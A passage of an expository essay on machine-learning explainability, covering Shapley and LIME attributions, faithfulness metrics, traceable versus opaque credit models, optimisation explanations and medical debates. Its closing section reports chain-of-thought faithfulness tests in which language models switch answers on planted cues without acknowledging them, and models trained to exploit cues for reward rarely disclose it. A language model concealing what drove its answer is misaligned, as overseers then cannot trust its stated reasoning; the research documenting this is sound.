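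Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in this second way but often assume independent inputs to simplify the calculation. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that in general the two versions agree only when the inputs are independent. Neither version is clearly better, because borrowing from everybody tests the model on combinations that may rarely occur, while borrowing from similar people can give a share to an input the model ignores, just because it is correlated with one the model uses.

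The comparison group also matters, as Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation showed. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for the notices in which American lenders must give their reasons for a refusal. The procedure allows various reference profiles, but its example uses a favourable one, at the 75th percentile of every input. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile near the pass mark, because the notice should show where the application fell short of approval. They seem right, since a comparison with an excellent applicant can bring up differences that had no bearing on the refusal.

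Methods also disagree with each other. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists what they count as disagreement between explanations. Their answers included different top features and opposite signs, and 18 of the 25 also looked carefully at the order of the top features. They were much less bothered by differences in the numbers themselves. By that standard, LIME and the first Shapley calculation agree about the loan at every neighbourhood width, but the second Shapley calculation disagrees with both.

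*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Dickerson and colleagues, 2023) proposes changing the model itself, so that developers can control during training how much explanation methods disagree. The lender would then have fewer conflicting explanations to deal with, but two methods can agree and both be misleading, especially if they share an assumption.

Even a single method may explain the same prediction differently each time. LIME draws its variants at random, so a second run can return different coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues expected the closeness weights to keep this noise small, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies the sampling as one of several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Sarpong and Commey also cite work in which adversaries changed attributions almost arbitrarily while barely changing the prediction. An applicant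 who receives one list of reasons cannot tell whether another run would have given different ones or whether someone manipulated them.

### What would happen if income rose

A share of −0.08 for income doesn't support advising the applicant to earn more. Suppose a simpler model uses only income, applicants are split equally among low, middle and high income bands, and this applicant is in the middle band.

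| Income band | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Middle | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| High | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Income's Shapley share is 0.72 − 0.76 = −0.04 in both models, but a higher income would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. Its main theorem covers any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the gap between the output and the baseline average. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the share it would get from its own function alone. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, have both properties.

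Imagine a user who sees only the share and has to decide whether the output rises or falls as income rises. Let specificity be the user's chance of recognising a rising model and sensitivity the chance of recognising a falling one, each for the least favourable model of its kind. Then, for sufficiently flexible models,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin scores 0.5 on both, so no way of reading the share is guaranteed to do better. The proof keeps the model the same near the applicant's income and changes it only for incomes far away. These changes can move the average, and with it the share, to any value. A rising model and a falling model can therefore have the same share.

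This result is narrower than Sarpong and Commey suggest when they describe it as a proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. Shapley values do meet the two requirements in the theorem, but meeting them doesn't answer the user's question. The theorem also concerns the worst case, and a bank's model might not be such a case.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore looked at averages too. For a very simple family of curves with one random coefficient, they proved that the sign of the share conflicts with the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and moved individual inputs up and down by a tenth of their range. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients predicted the direction of the effect about as well as chance. LIME and simple gradients could do better on tabular data, but no method did much better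 than chance on images.

To find out what happens when income rises, they suggest simply running the model with a higher income. In the experiments, they made 20 copies of each case, raised or lowered one input slightly in each, and compared the outputs. A lender can do the same in a fraction of a second. It could also build the model so that the output never falls as income rises, but then the applicant would learn the direction from that guarantee, not from the share.

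Shapley values can also hide the input most worth correcting. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to a measure of default risk, but only when they occur together. A past delinquency adds 3 on its own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, assigning 2 to each input, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the delinquency and the inquiries. But correcting either input in the pair would lower the risk measure by 4, more than correcting either of the listed inputs. If the credit use figure was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

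Ranking inputs by the effect of correcting each one alone would work in that example but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two inputs is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither input would appear in the notice.

### Whole models and single decisions

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measures complexity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that computes a function. Rao proves that the simplest error-free explanation of a whole model is exactly as complex as the model, and that any appreciably simpler explanation must give a different output for at least one input. This is because a simpler program that matched the model on every input would itself be a program for the model, so the model would be less complex than assumed.

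That makes the theorem hard to dispute but also less alarming than it sounds. The "at least one input" might be one unusual application in a billion. A model with millions of parameters may also compute something simple. A short and perfect explanation would then exist, though nobody may know how to find it. Even a short program can be hard to understand. The theorem limits how far anyone can compress a model without error, which is only loosely related to how well people can understand it.

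The usual reply is that a decision needs only a local explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues argued for LIME on this basis, saying that an explanation should at least match the model's behaviour near the case, even if it fails elsewhere. Rao's framework partly supports this argument. For a given complexity, the best local explanation is never less accurate than the best global one, since it has to match the model on fewer inputs. If the model changes smoothly, a single number is enough to approximate its output in a small enough neighbourhood.

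That last result shows a weakness in the reply. Suppose the output changes by at most 0.01 for every 1,000 of income. Then "about 0.72" describes the model to within 0.02 for every income within 2,000 of the applicant's. That description is simple, local and accurate, but useless to someone who wants to know why the application failed. A good local explanation also has to answer the person's question, which for a refused applicant usually means describing how the output changes between their case and the pass mark.

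A partial account can be better than an approximate one here. The counterfactual "with a clean record, the output would have been 0.81" gives the model's actual output without approximation, but it covers only one altered application. The output of boosted trees changes in steps, so an applicant who learns that 33,000 would pass cannot be certain that 34,000 would. An auditor assessing how the lender treats all its applicants needs far more than a collection of such statements, and Rao's limit applies to the auditor in full.

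### Measuring faithfulness

Explanations of opaque models cannot be checked against a known correct answer. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on how to evaluate explanations automatically. They sorted the measures into 41 groups and found no agreed standard. They point out that looking at an explanation is not enough to judge it, because an odd one may mean either that the explanation method failed or that the model uses odd evidence, and a plausible one may still be wrong.

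Most tests of faithfulness therefore change the inputs and check whether the output responds as the explanation implies. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight of these tests in a common form and found that they check different claims. Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's score for its decision drops when the tester removes the inputs named in the explanation. Sufficiency measures how close the score stays to its original value when the tester keeps only those inputs. If a model refuses anyone with a low income or a missed payment, and an applicant has both, the explanation "low income" does perfectly on sufficiency but fails completely on comprehensiveness, because the model would still refuse the applicant for the missed payment. If the model refuses only people with both, the results are reversed.

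A third test, infidelity, is the average squared difference between the change predicted from the shares and the actual change. In the loan example, the Shapley shares and the coefficients from LIME with a very narrow neighbourhood illustrate how much depends on the details.

| Inputs hidden | Actual rise in output | Rise predicted by Shapley | Rise predicted by narrow LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
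| Missed payment | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Both | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

If the tester hides one input at a time, LIME is perfectly faithful and Shapley is not. If all three rows count equally, Shapley is more faithful, with an infidelity of 0.0006 against LIME's 0.0012. A lender could honestly cite whichever result favours its preferred method as evidence that the method is more faithful.

Shanklin and colleagues proved that any one of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the other two. They take this to show that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement, not a meaningless one. They think someone must also specify what the explanation claims, which comparisons test that claim and how to combine the results. The explanation's purpose can settle some of these choices. They think the purpose of a refusal notice, for example,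 settles the reference profile but not how to treat inputs that act together.

A test can also favour a method that shares its assumptions. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) compared four ways of finding which columns of a database matter to a model. The three that remove columns in the same way got closely matching faithfulness scores, while the fourth, which learns which columns to mask, got very different scores. But the test removed columns the same way as those three methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

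More direct tests change features inside the model and measure the effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports such an experiment on 116 internal features of a language model. In the linear part of the experiment, SHAP's importance scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the measured effects. For the direction of the effects, the correlation was −0.05, which is close to zero. The weights of a simple linear model had a correlation of 0.41.

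In Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models, an input's share is its weight times the difference between its value and the average value. An applicant with a below-average income gets a negative share for income even though higher incomes raise the model's score. The sign therefore depends on whether the applicant's income is above or below average, as well as on whether higher incomes raise or lower the score.

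Work in 2025 and 2026 has clarified what explanations mean more than it has removed their limits. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution. If the lender stated its comparison group and how it filled in unknown inputs, another analyst could at least recompute the −0.08 and check whether another reasonable choice would change the main reason.

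### Different causes behind the same records

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes how the model predicts, not why borrowers default. Suppose past records show that people with a missed payment default more often. Late fees may push them deeper into debt, or an unstable income may cause both the missed payment and the default. In the first case, the lender could prevent defaults by waiving the fees. In the second, waiving them would do little, and a flexible repayment schedule might work better. A model trained on the records can predict defaults equally well in either case.

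Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, state the problem formally. Let o stand for everything in the records and z for a hidden cause. Any account of how they go together has the form

p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

The records determine p(o), the frequency of each observation. They do not constrain q, the chance of each hidden cause given the observation, so infinitely many accounts of the causes fit the records equally well. More records of the same kind would not rule any of these out. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of an epidemic. With, say, 1,000 recorded cases, there may have been 10,000 infections of which a tenth were recorded, or 2,000 of which half were.

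Missing inputs cause a related error, and a standard formula gives its size. Suppose that each extra 1,000 of income raises the chance of repayment by 0.01, and each extra 1,000 of savings raises it by 0.02. Applicants who earn 1,000 more also have 500 more in savings on average. A simple linear model that never sees savings will find an income effect of

0.01 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.02

An explanation that reports 0.02 is faithful to this model. The lender is right to use that figure for forecasting, because a higher income is a sign of higher savings. But an applicant who gets a pay rise and spends it all gains only 0.01. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their counterfactuals use no causal model, and they defend the counterfactuals mainly as a way to find errors in the data and to show what would change the model's output.

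Mukundan and colleagues argue that only new kinds of evidence or well-justified assumptions can settle such questions. The lender could start recording savings, or waive late fees for a random group of borrowers and see whether fewer of them default. The first lender would have to do the same. Anyone can read in its points table that a missed payment loses a borrower 15 points, but the table does not show whether missing a payment makes people default or only identifies those who were already going to.

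## Performance comparisons: what traceable methods give up

The second lender needs post-hoc explanations only because it uses an opaque model. If a traceable model predicted repayment equally well, the lender could switch to it and avoid most of the problems with attributions. Researchers can measure how much accuracy the lender would lose by switching. On credit data the loss is usually very small, if models much larger than a points table count as traceable.

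### Rudin's case for traceable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should use traceable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She calls it a myth that accuracy always comes at the expense of transparency, particularly for structured data (tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age or income). The statistician David Hand had already found by the mid-2000s that simple models often achieve more than 90 percent of the predictive power of complex ones, according to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020).

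Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 facts about each person, but Rudin reports that three rules based only on age and the number of past crimes predict rearrest equally well. If clerks enter 1 percent of the 130 items wrongly, about 73 percent of forms will contain at least one error. COMPAS also leaves out how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves, which they can do only if they know it is missing. With the three rules, they could see what was missing by reading them.

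Rudin also objects to post-hoc explanations in general. If a simple model imitates an opaque one and agrees with it on 90 percent of cases, it misdescribes the other 10 percent. If it agreed on every case, nobody would need the opaque model. This objection is strong against explanations that imitate a whole model, but weaker against counterfactuals, which do not imitate the model.

Rudin is also suspicious of benchmarks because they compare models on a fixed dataset. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on any fixed version of the data. The team gained much more by reading its models, finding faults in the records and correcting them. Her account is plausible, but it's hard to say how much of the gain required a traceable model, since LIME exposed a similar fault in the opaque newsgroup classifier.

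### Traceable models are products of optimisation

A program that searches for a points table typically minimises

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of inputs used

and allows only whole-number points. The constant λ sets how much an extra line must improve the table to earn its place. If λ is 0.005, an input stays only if it corrects at least 5 predictions in every 1,000. With 20 inputs and points from −5 to 5, there are 11²⁰ possible tables, or about 7 × 10²⁰, so the program needs ways to rule out most of them without trying each one.

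Decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions, raise a similar problem. At each step, the usual algorithm for building them picks the question that best separates the outcomes, without considering which questions could follow. Suppose that people with high incomes repay only short loans and people with low incomes repay only long ones. Income alone may not help predict repayment, and loan length alone may not either, so the algorithm may leave out both, although together they predict every outcome.

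Optimal-tree methods instead score each whole tree by its share of errors plus a penalty for each end point. If the best tree so far scores 0.20, and part of another tree guarantees a score of at least 0.21, the program can discard every tree that contains that part. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 traceable methods, including one optimal-tree method, on 216 datasets. They found that methods which search for small models take significantly longer to train, and call this an "interpretability tax".

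Additive models allow more detail. Each input has its own graph, and the score is the sum of the values read off the graphs:

score = b + f₁(income) + f₂(payment record) + f₃(time in job) + …

As *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) explains, a points table is a special case of an additive model in which every graph is a few flat steps. The most widely tested additive model is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which is built by almost the same procedure as the second lender's boosted trees. According to *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (2018), the algorithm cycles through the inputs repeatedly, adding a small tree for each. Each tree uses only one input, so the program can later merge all the income trees into one graph of income. Many EBMs also include graphs for pairs of inputs.

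An EBM is traceable in the sense used here because a patient loan officer could look up its twenty or thirty values and add them. But it usually has more than the seven or so items that people can take in at once, a limit Rudin also cites. Much of the evidence that traceable models perform as well as opaque ones comes from EBMs, so it is weaker evidence that three rules or a ten-line table would do so.

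### Accuracy on tabular data

Most of these comparisons use a measure called AUC. In lending, this is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 kinds of model, most of them heavily tuned, on the 51 datasets that met its criteria for realistic prediction tasks, out of 1,053 from earlier benchmarks. Four of the datasets concern credit, and the table compares the EBM with LightGBM (a version of boosted trees), a linear model and the best result of any method.

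| Dataset | Linear model | EBM | LightGBM | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German loans (1,000 cases) | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.796 |
| Home-equity credit (10,459) | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Credit card default (30,000) | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| Give Me Some Credit (150,000) | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.867 |

On the home-equity data, the best model would rank 2 more pairs of borrowers correctly than the EBM out of every 1,000. The gap is larger on the German loans, but results there varied by about 0.02 between splits of the data, so the gap may be due to chance. The linear model does clearly worse on the two largest datasets. A conventional scorecard might do better than the linear model, because sorting an input into categories lets the score follow a curve.

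Outside credit, the EBM sometimes performs much worse than the best model. When predicting whether drivers would accept a coupon, it had an AUC of 0.807, against 0.852 for the best model. When predicting the noise from a wing section in a wind tunnel, it had a typical error of 1.94 decibels, against 1.07. Across all 51 datasets, the best method's error was on average 14.4 percent lower than the EBM's, 8.3 percent lower than LightGBM's and 30.6 percent lower than the linear model's.

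Shorter models give up a little more predictive performance. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) tested two compact rule models on 40 datasets. Their mean AUCs were 0.9105 and 0.9048, against 0.9174 for LightGBM and 0.9188 for the EBM. The EBM ranked first because of the 16 artificial datasets in the collection; on the 24 real ones, LightGBM's average works out very slightly higher. A lender who wants a small model will probably have to try several kinds, because Billa and colleagues found no stable ranking among traceable methods in classification and could not predict from a dataset's characteristics which method would perform best.

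Since 2025, pretrained tabular models have overtaken boosted trees on most benchmarks and are now the strongest competitors to traceable methods. Developers train a large neural network on artificial tables. A lender then supplies its past loans and a new application, and the network predicts the outcome with no further training. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) finds some recognisable steps inside one of these networks but still describes its processing as opaque. An applicant would need both the network's parameters and the lender's past loans to recompute a prediction.

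Prior Labs' report on its own model, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), gives the model an Elo rating of 1866 on the TabArena datasets, against 1404 for tuned LightGBM. On the Elo scale, which is also used in chess, a lead of 400 points means that the stronger side should win about ten times out of eleven. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a rival model with a rating of 1904 ranked only fourth among 109 entries.

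Such ratings count wins and ignore margins, so a model that was better by only 0.001 on every dataset would have a very high rating. The ratings also come from random splits of the data, whereas a lender uses data on past borrowers to make predictions about future ones. Prior Labs found that carefully tuned conventional neural networks still did best on the datasets in another benchmark, which has many splits by time.

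The most direct evidence on the performance gap between an EBM and a pretrained model comes from health data. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, used 442,067 responses to an American survey to identify people who had ever had a heart attack. The EBM's AUC was 0.8430, compared with 0.8405 for plain logistic regression, 0.8439 for the best boosted trees and 0.8440 for TabICL, a pretrained model. The EBM scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

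The choice of columns mattered far more than the choice of model. Many earlier studies of such surveys had reported AUCs near 0.89. Bin Tareaf and colleagues matched that figure only when they included columns for an earlier heart disease diagnosis and a chest scan, both of which usually follow from the disease. Without these columns, every model's AUC fell by about 0.05, more than ten times the gap between the best and worst remaining models.

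In the same study, the EBM with a single threshold detected 89.0 percent of men's heart attacks but only 75.4 percent of women's. The model's graphs helped the researchers understand this gap by showing how sex combined with age, general health and smoking. By editing the graphs and adjusting the starting score for each sex, they cut the gap to about one percentage point. Giving each sex its own threshold worked equally well, and because that method also works for an opaque model, closing the gap did not require traceability.

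### Images and language

For images and language, no traceable model performs nearly as well as a neural network. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, and none of them means much alone. If a tumour appears ten pixels further to the left, it changes a different set of numbers. A points table needs inputs that mean the same thing in every case, as income does. Somebody would first have to describe the picture in those terms, for example by the size of a shadow and the smoothness of its edge, and the table could not use anything the description left out.

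A word's effect depends on the words around it, but an additive model would have to give "not" the same contribution in "not late" as in "not paid". Rudin accepts that neural networks brought major gains in computer vision, and she hopes that designers can make them partly transparent without losing those gains. Partial transparency would be welcome, but it is much weaker than the transparency of a sum that an applicant can redo. Currently, the only models that can give advice in fluent sentences are opaque.

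### Many models, equally accurate

Rudin and her colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect simple models to do well on data such as loans. The statistician Leo Breiman observed that many quite different models often fit the same data almost equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) defines the Rashomon set as all the models f whose error L is within a small tolerance θ of the lowest:

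L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ

A large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) introduced this argument, and *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) restates it geometrically. The geometric version represents every possible model as a point in space, with similar models close together, and assumes that every complicated model has a simple one nearby that gives nearly the same outputs. If the Rashomon set is large, some complicated model in it is probably surrounded, out to some distance, by other models in the set. Its simple neighbour is then one of them.

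Randomness in outcomes is one reason many models can be nearly as accurate as the best one. Suppose a lender tests models on 1,000 loans and the best one is right 80 percent of the time. Chance moves the measured accuracy by about 1.3 percentage points either way, so the lender cannot reliably distinguish that model from one that is right 79 percent of the time. If loans were so predictable that the best model was right 99.9 percent of the time, chance would move the figure by only 0.1 points, and the lender could detect a model that was one point worse. When outcomes are noisy, complicated models also tend to fit random patterns in the training data. Analysts therefore use simpler models, and a larger share of those are nearly as good as the best.

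*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) makes an exception for outcomes that a complicated function determines without any randomness. The wind-tunnel data are probably close to this case, and the EBM's error on them was nearly twice that of the best model. Whether a photograph shows a cat is hardly random either. The coupon result is harder to explain this way, since people's answers about coupons are surely somewhat unpredictable. Perhaps the other assumption fails there. If a coupon's appeal depends on the combination of time, place and company, a sum of separate graphs will not perform nearly as well as the best model.

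The theory gives the lender a good reason to look for a simple model before buying an opaque one. But it does not guarantee that a simple model exists for a given dataset, and finding one may take a long search.

A large Rashomon set also produces predictive multiplicity, because models with the same overall accuracy can be wrong about different people. In the heart study, the EBM's predictions had a correlation of 0.986 to 0.991 with those of the tree-based models, but only 0.83 with those of the pretrained models, although the AUCs differed by less than 0.005.

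A standard formula turns a correlation r into a rough rate of conflicting decisions. If both sets of scores followed a joint normal distribution and each model flagged the riskier half of the population, the two would disagree about this share of people:

arccos(r) ÷ π

The share is 19 percent for a correlation of 0.83 and 4.5 percent for a correlation of 0.99. The 19 percent figure may be too high for the heart study, because Bin Tareaf and colleagues gave extra weight to heart attack cases when they trained the EBM but not when they used the pretrained models. This difference can lower the correlation even if both kinds of model rank people in much the same order.

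A decision based on a traceable model may still be open to challenge. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found that different algorithms for fitting additive models can be equally accurate on the same data yet produce contradictory graphs of a factor's effect. A lender might tell applicants that long employment raises their score, while an equally accurate model from another algorithm shows no such effect. A refused applicant may then have the same ground for appeal as with an opaque model.

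### Plans and allocations

Some systems recommend a whole plan, such as how many nurses to put on each shift, instead of predicting an outcome. These optimisers can be opaque even though their goal and limits are stated, because the search that produces the plan is too long to follow. But for one important class of problems, a few numbers are enough to explain the plan completely.

Suppose a workshop makes desks and bookcases. A desk takes 3 hours and 1 board and earns a profit of 30. A bookcase takes 2 hours and 2 boards and earns 40. The workshop has 12 hours and 8 boards a day. With d desks and b bookcases, the problem is to

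maximise 30d + 40b

subject to 3d + 2b ≤ 12 (hours) and d + 2b ≤ 8 (boards)

This is a linear programme, because the profit and the limits are all weighted sums. The best plan is 2 desks and 3 bookcases, for a profit of 180. It uses all the hours and boards, so both limits are binding. A paint room with space for 10 items would not add a binding limit, since the plan makes only 5.

Each limit has a shadow price, the amount by which the best profit would rise with one more unit. At the right prices, the hours and boards in each product are worth exactly what the product earns:

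3 × hour + 1 × board = 30

2 × hour + 2 × board = 40

In the solution, an extra hour is worth 5, an extra board is worth 15, and extra space in the paint room is worth nothing. A manager can use these prices to answer most of the questions likely to come up. Overtime is worthwhile if an extra hour costs less than 5. The plan includes no stools because each would earn 12 but use 1 hour and 1 board, which are worth 20 together. The figure of 5 holds only while the workshop has between 8 and 24 hours.

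The shadow prices also prove that the plan is the best one. No product earns more than the value of the resources it uses, and all the resources together are worth 12 × 5 + 8 × 15 = 180, so no plan can earn more than the 180 this plan earns. Checking that no better plan exists is usually the hard part, but here the manager can do it with a few multiplications and does not have to trust the software.

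The account no longer holds when the plan must consist of whole items. A workshop can plan to make half a desk if it can finish the desk the next day, but a hospital cannot send half a nurse to a ward. The table shows the workshop's best profit as it adds hours, both when fractions are allowed and when they are not.

| Hours available | Fractions allowed | Whole items only |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 180 | 180 |
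| 13 | 185 | 180 |
| 14 | 190 | 180 |
| 15 | 195 | 180 |
| 16 | 200 | 200 |

If the workshop can make only whole items, the next three hours are worth nothing and the fourth is worth 20. At 15 hours the best plan is still 2 desks and 3 bookcases, which leaves 3 hours idle. In a linear programme, idle hours would mean that more time is worthless, but here one more hour would let the workshop switch to 4 desks and 2 bookcases and earn 20 more. The shadow prices also no longer prove that the plan is the best one. At 15 hours, they show only that no plan can earn more than 195, so a plan that earns 190 might still exist. Somebody has to check the alternatives to rule that out. The workshop has only a handful, but a hospital roster may have too many to list.

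Counterfactual explanations are one remedy. For a linear programme, they identify the smallest change to the problem that would lead to a different plan. Stools would enter the workshop's plan if they earned 20 instead of 12. No saving in labour alone would be enough, because each stool uses board worth 15. These explanations leave the plan unchanged but take extra computation. If several numbers can change at once, the program has to search for altered problems and work out the best plan for each.

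Goerigk and Hartisch (2022), in *A Framework for Inherently Interpretable Optimization Models*, propose building the explanation into the plan. They point out that an optimiser may return a completely different plan when circumstances change, and that people are reluctant to accept such plans. In 2017, for example, many parents in Boston rejected an optimised school timetable. Their method produces a small decision tree that shows which plan applies in which circumstances. It chooses the tree's questions and plans together so that the tree performs as well as possible over a range of cases. A faster, approximate version handles large problems.

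The workshop could adopt such a rule: if a bookcase earns at least 20, make 2 desks and 3 bookcases, and otherwise make 4 desks. If a desk always earns 30, the rule is optimal until the profit on a bookcase passes 60, after which making 4 bookcases and no desks earns more. At a profit of 61, the rule earns 243 instead of 244. At 70, it earns 270 instead of 280, a loss of just under 4 percent. Many managers would willingly accept that loss for a rule they can post on the wall, although the loss grows as bookcases become more profitable.

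Researchers have since tried to reduce this loss in performance. *Feature-Based Interpretable Surrogates for Optimization* (Goerigk, Hartisch and colleagues, 2024) uses more general rules that leave the decision-maker some freedom, and reports better solutions than the earlier trees gave. *Towards Robust Interpretable Surrogates for Optimization* (Goerigk, Hartisch and Merten, 2024) designs trees that perform better when the numbers in the problem are uncertain. With any of these methods, the manager can compare the rule with the unrestricted optimum on past cases to see how much money or how many hours the traceable rule loses.

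### When errors cost lives

Some philosophers and physicians argue that in medicine a well-tested opaque system is sometimes preferable to a traceable one. They point out that doctors have never insisted on knowing how a treatment works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't know exactly why lithium steadies mood. They use both because experience and trials show that the drugs help.

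Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove the whole breast and much surrounding tissue because they believed this would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed otherwise. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, expecting to protect them, but more of them developed the disease than in the comparison group. If medical theories are this unreliable, a system whose advice can be justified in medical terms may be no safer than one with only a good record.

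Supporters of this view add that a doctor's own judgement is also opaque, and harder to test than software. They conclude that giving up accuracy for transparency is justified only if it benefits patients more than the extra errors harm them. If 10,000 people in a screening programme have a disease, a test that finds 88 percent of them misses 200 more people than one that finds 90 percent.

In the standard counterexample, a neural network predicted pneumonia deaths more accurately than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The prediction matched the records because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. Using it to decide who could safely go home would have put those patients in danger. The researchers preferred a less accurate, traceable model in which they could see the effect of asthma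 and correct it.

The pneumonia case is compatible with the argument for opaque systems, but it shows that a system tested only on past records is not "well-tested". The network would have passed such a test, since its predictions about those patients were right. Only a test of the decisions doctors make with the system, ideally in a randomised trial, would have revealed the danger. Where no such trial exists, being able to read the model is a real safeguard.

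*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against letting opaque systems act autonomously in medicine, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. That distinction seems reasonable for scans, where a traceable model would miss far more tumours. The argument that opaque models save lives does much less to justify a lender's use of one. On the home-equity data, the opaque model's advantage over the EBM was 2 pairs of borrowers in 1,000.

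## Tests on language models: whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A lender could also paste the loan application into a language model and ask whether to approve it. The reply might be "Refuse, because the debts are high for this income and there is a recent missed payment". But the model generates its reasons the same way as its verdict, by repeatedly computing a likely next word from the text so far. It has no record like MYCIN's history tree that shows how it reached the verdict.

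Training does little to make a model's stated reasons match the computation that produced its answer. Developers first train the model to continue human text, then reward it for correct answers and for replies that people rate highly. A plausible explanation can earn the same reward whether or not it describes that computation accurately. Even so, many researchers treat written reasoning as showing how the model reached its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *CoT Is Not Explainability*, estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using such reasoning treat it this way, including 16 of 42 on medical AI.

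### Reasoning before and after the answer

A language model computes each new word from everything already written, so reasoning written before the answer can influence it, but a justification written afterwards cannot. Researchers call the reasoning before the answer a chain of thought, or CoT, and developers train "reasoning models" to write a long one before they reply. The reply may include a shorter set of reasons, which is often all that a loan officer reads.

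A model may write out its reasoning before answering without using it to reach the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes from a question to an answer, one through the written reasoning and one that bypasses it. If the model takes the second route, someone could change the reasoning without changing the answer.

### Adding a cue and looking for it in the reasoning

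The most common test of faithfulness adds a cue to the question. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say C. They then repeat the question with a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. The result is a disclosure rate:

disclosure rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue ÷ all answers that switched to the cue

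If 200 of 1,000 answers switch and the reasoning acknowledges the cue in 50 of those, the rate is 25 percent. The other 800 answers do not count, because the cue had no visible effect on them. Some of the 200 might have switched anyway, since small changes in wording can alter a model's answer, and in those cases reasoning that leaves out the cue is not unfaithful.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added cues such as an authority's suggested answer or a pattern in the position of the correct answers. These systematically changed the models' answers, but the written explanations did not mention the cues.

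In 2025 Anthropic researchers applied the test to two reasoning models. They used six types of cue, including an expert's opinion, a visual pattern, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and an answer obtained through unauthorised access. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25 percent of the cases where it changed the model's answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 percent. When further training taught models to exploit cues for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

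Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, including DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The 498 questions covered general knowledge and graduate-level science, and cues changed 10,276 answers. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 percent, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the cues were more explicit, that the model may have changed and that the judge applied a broader standard.

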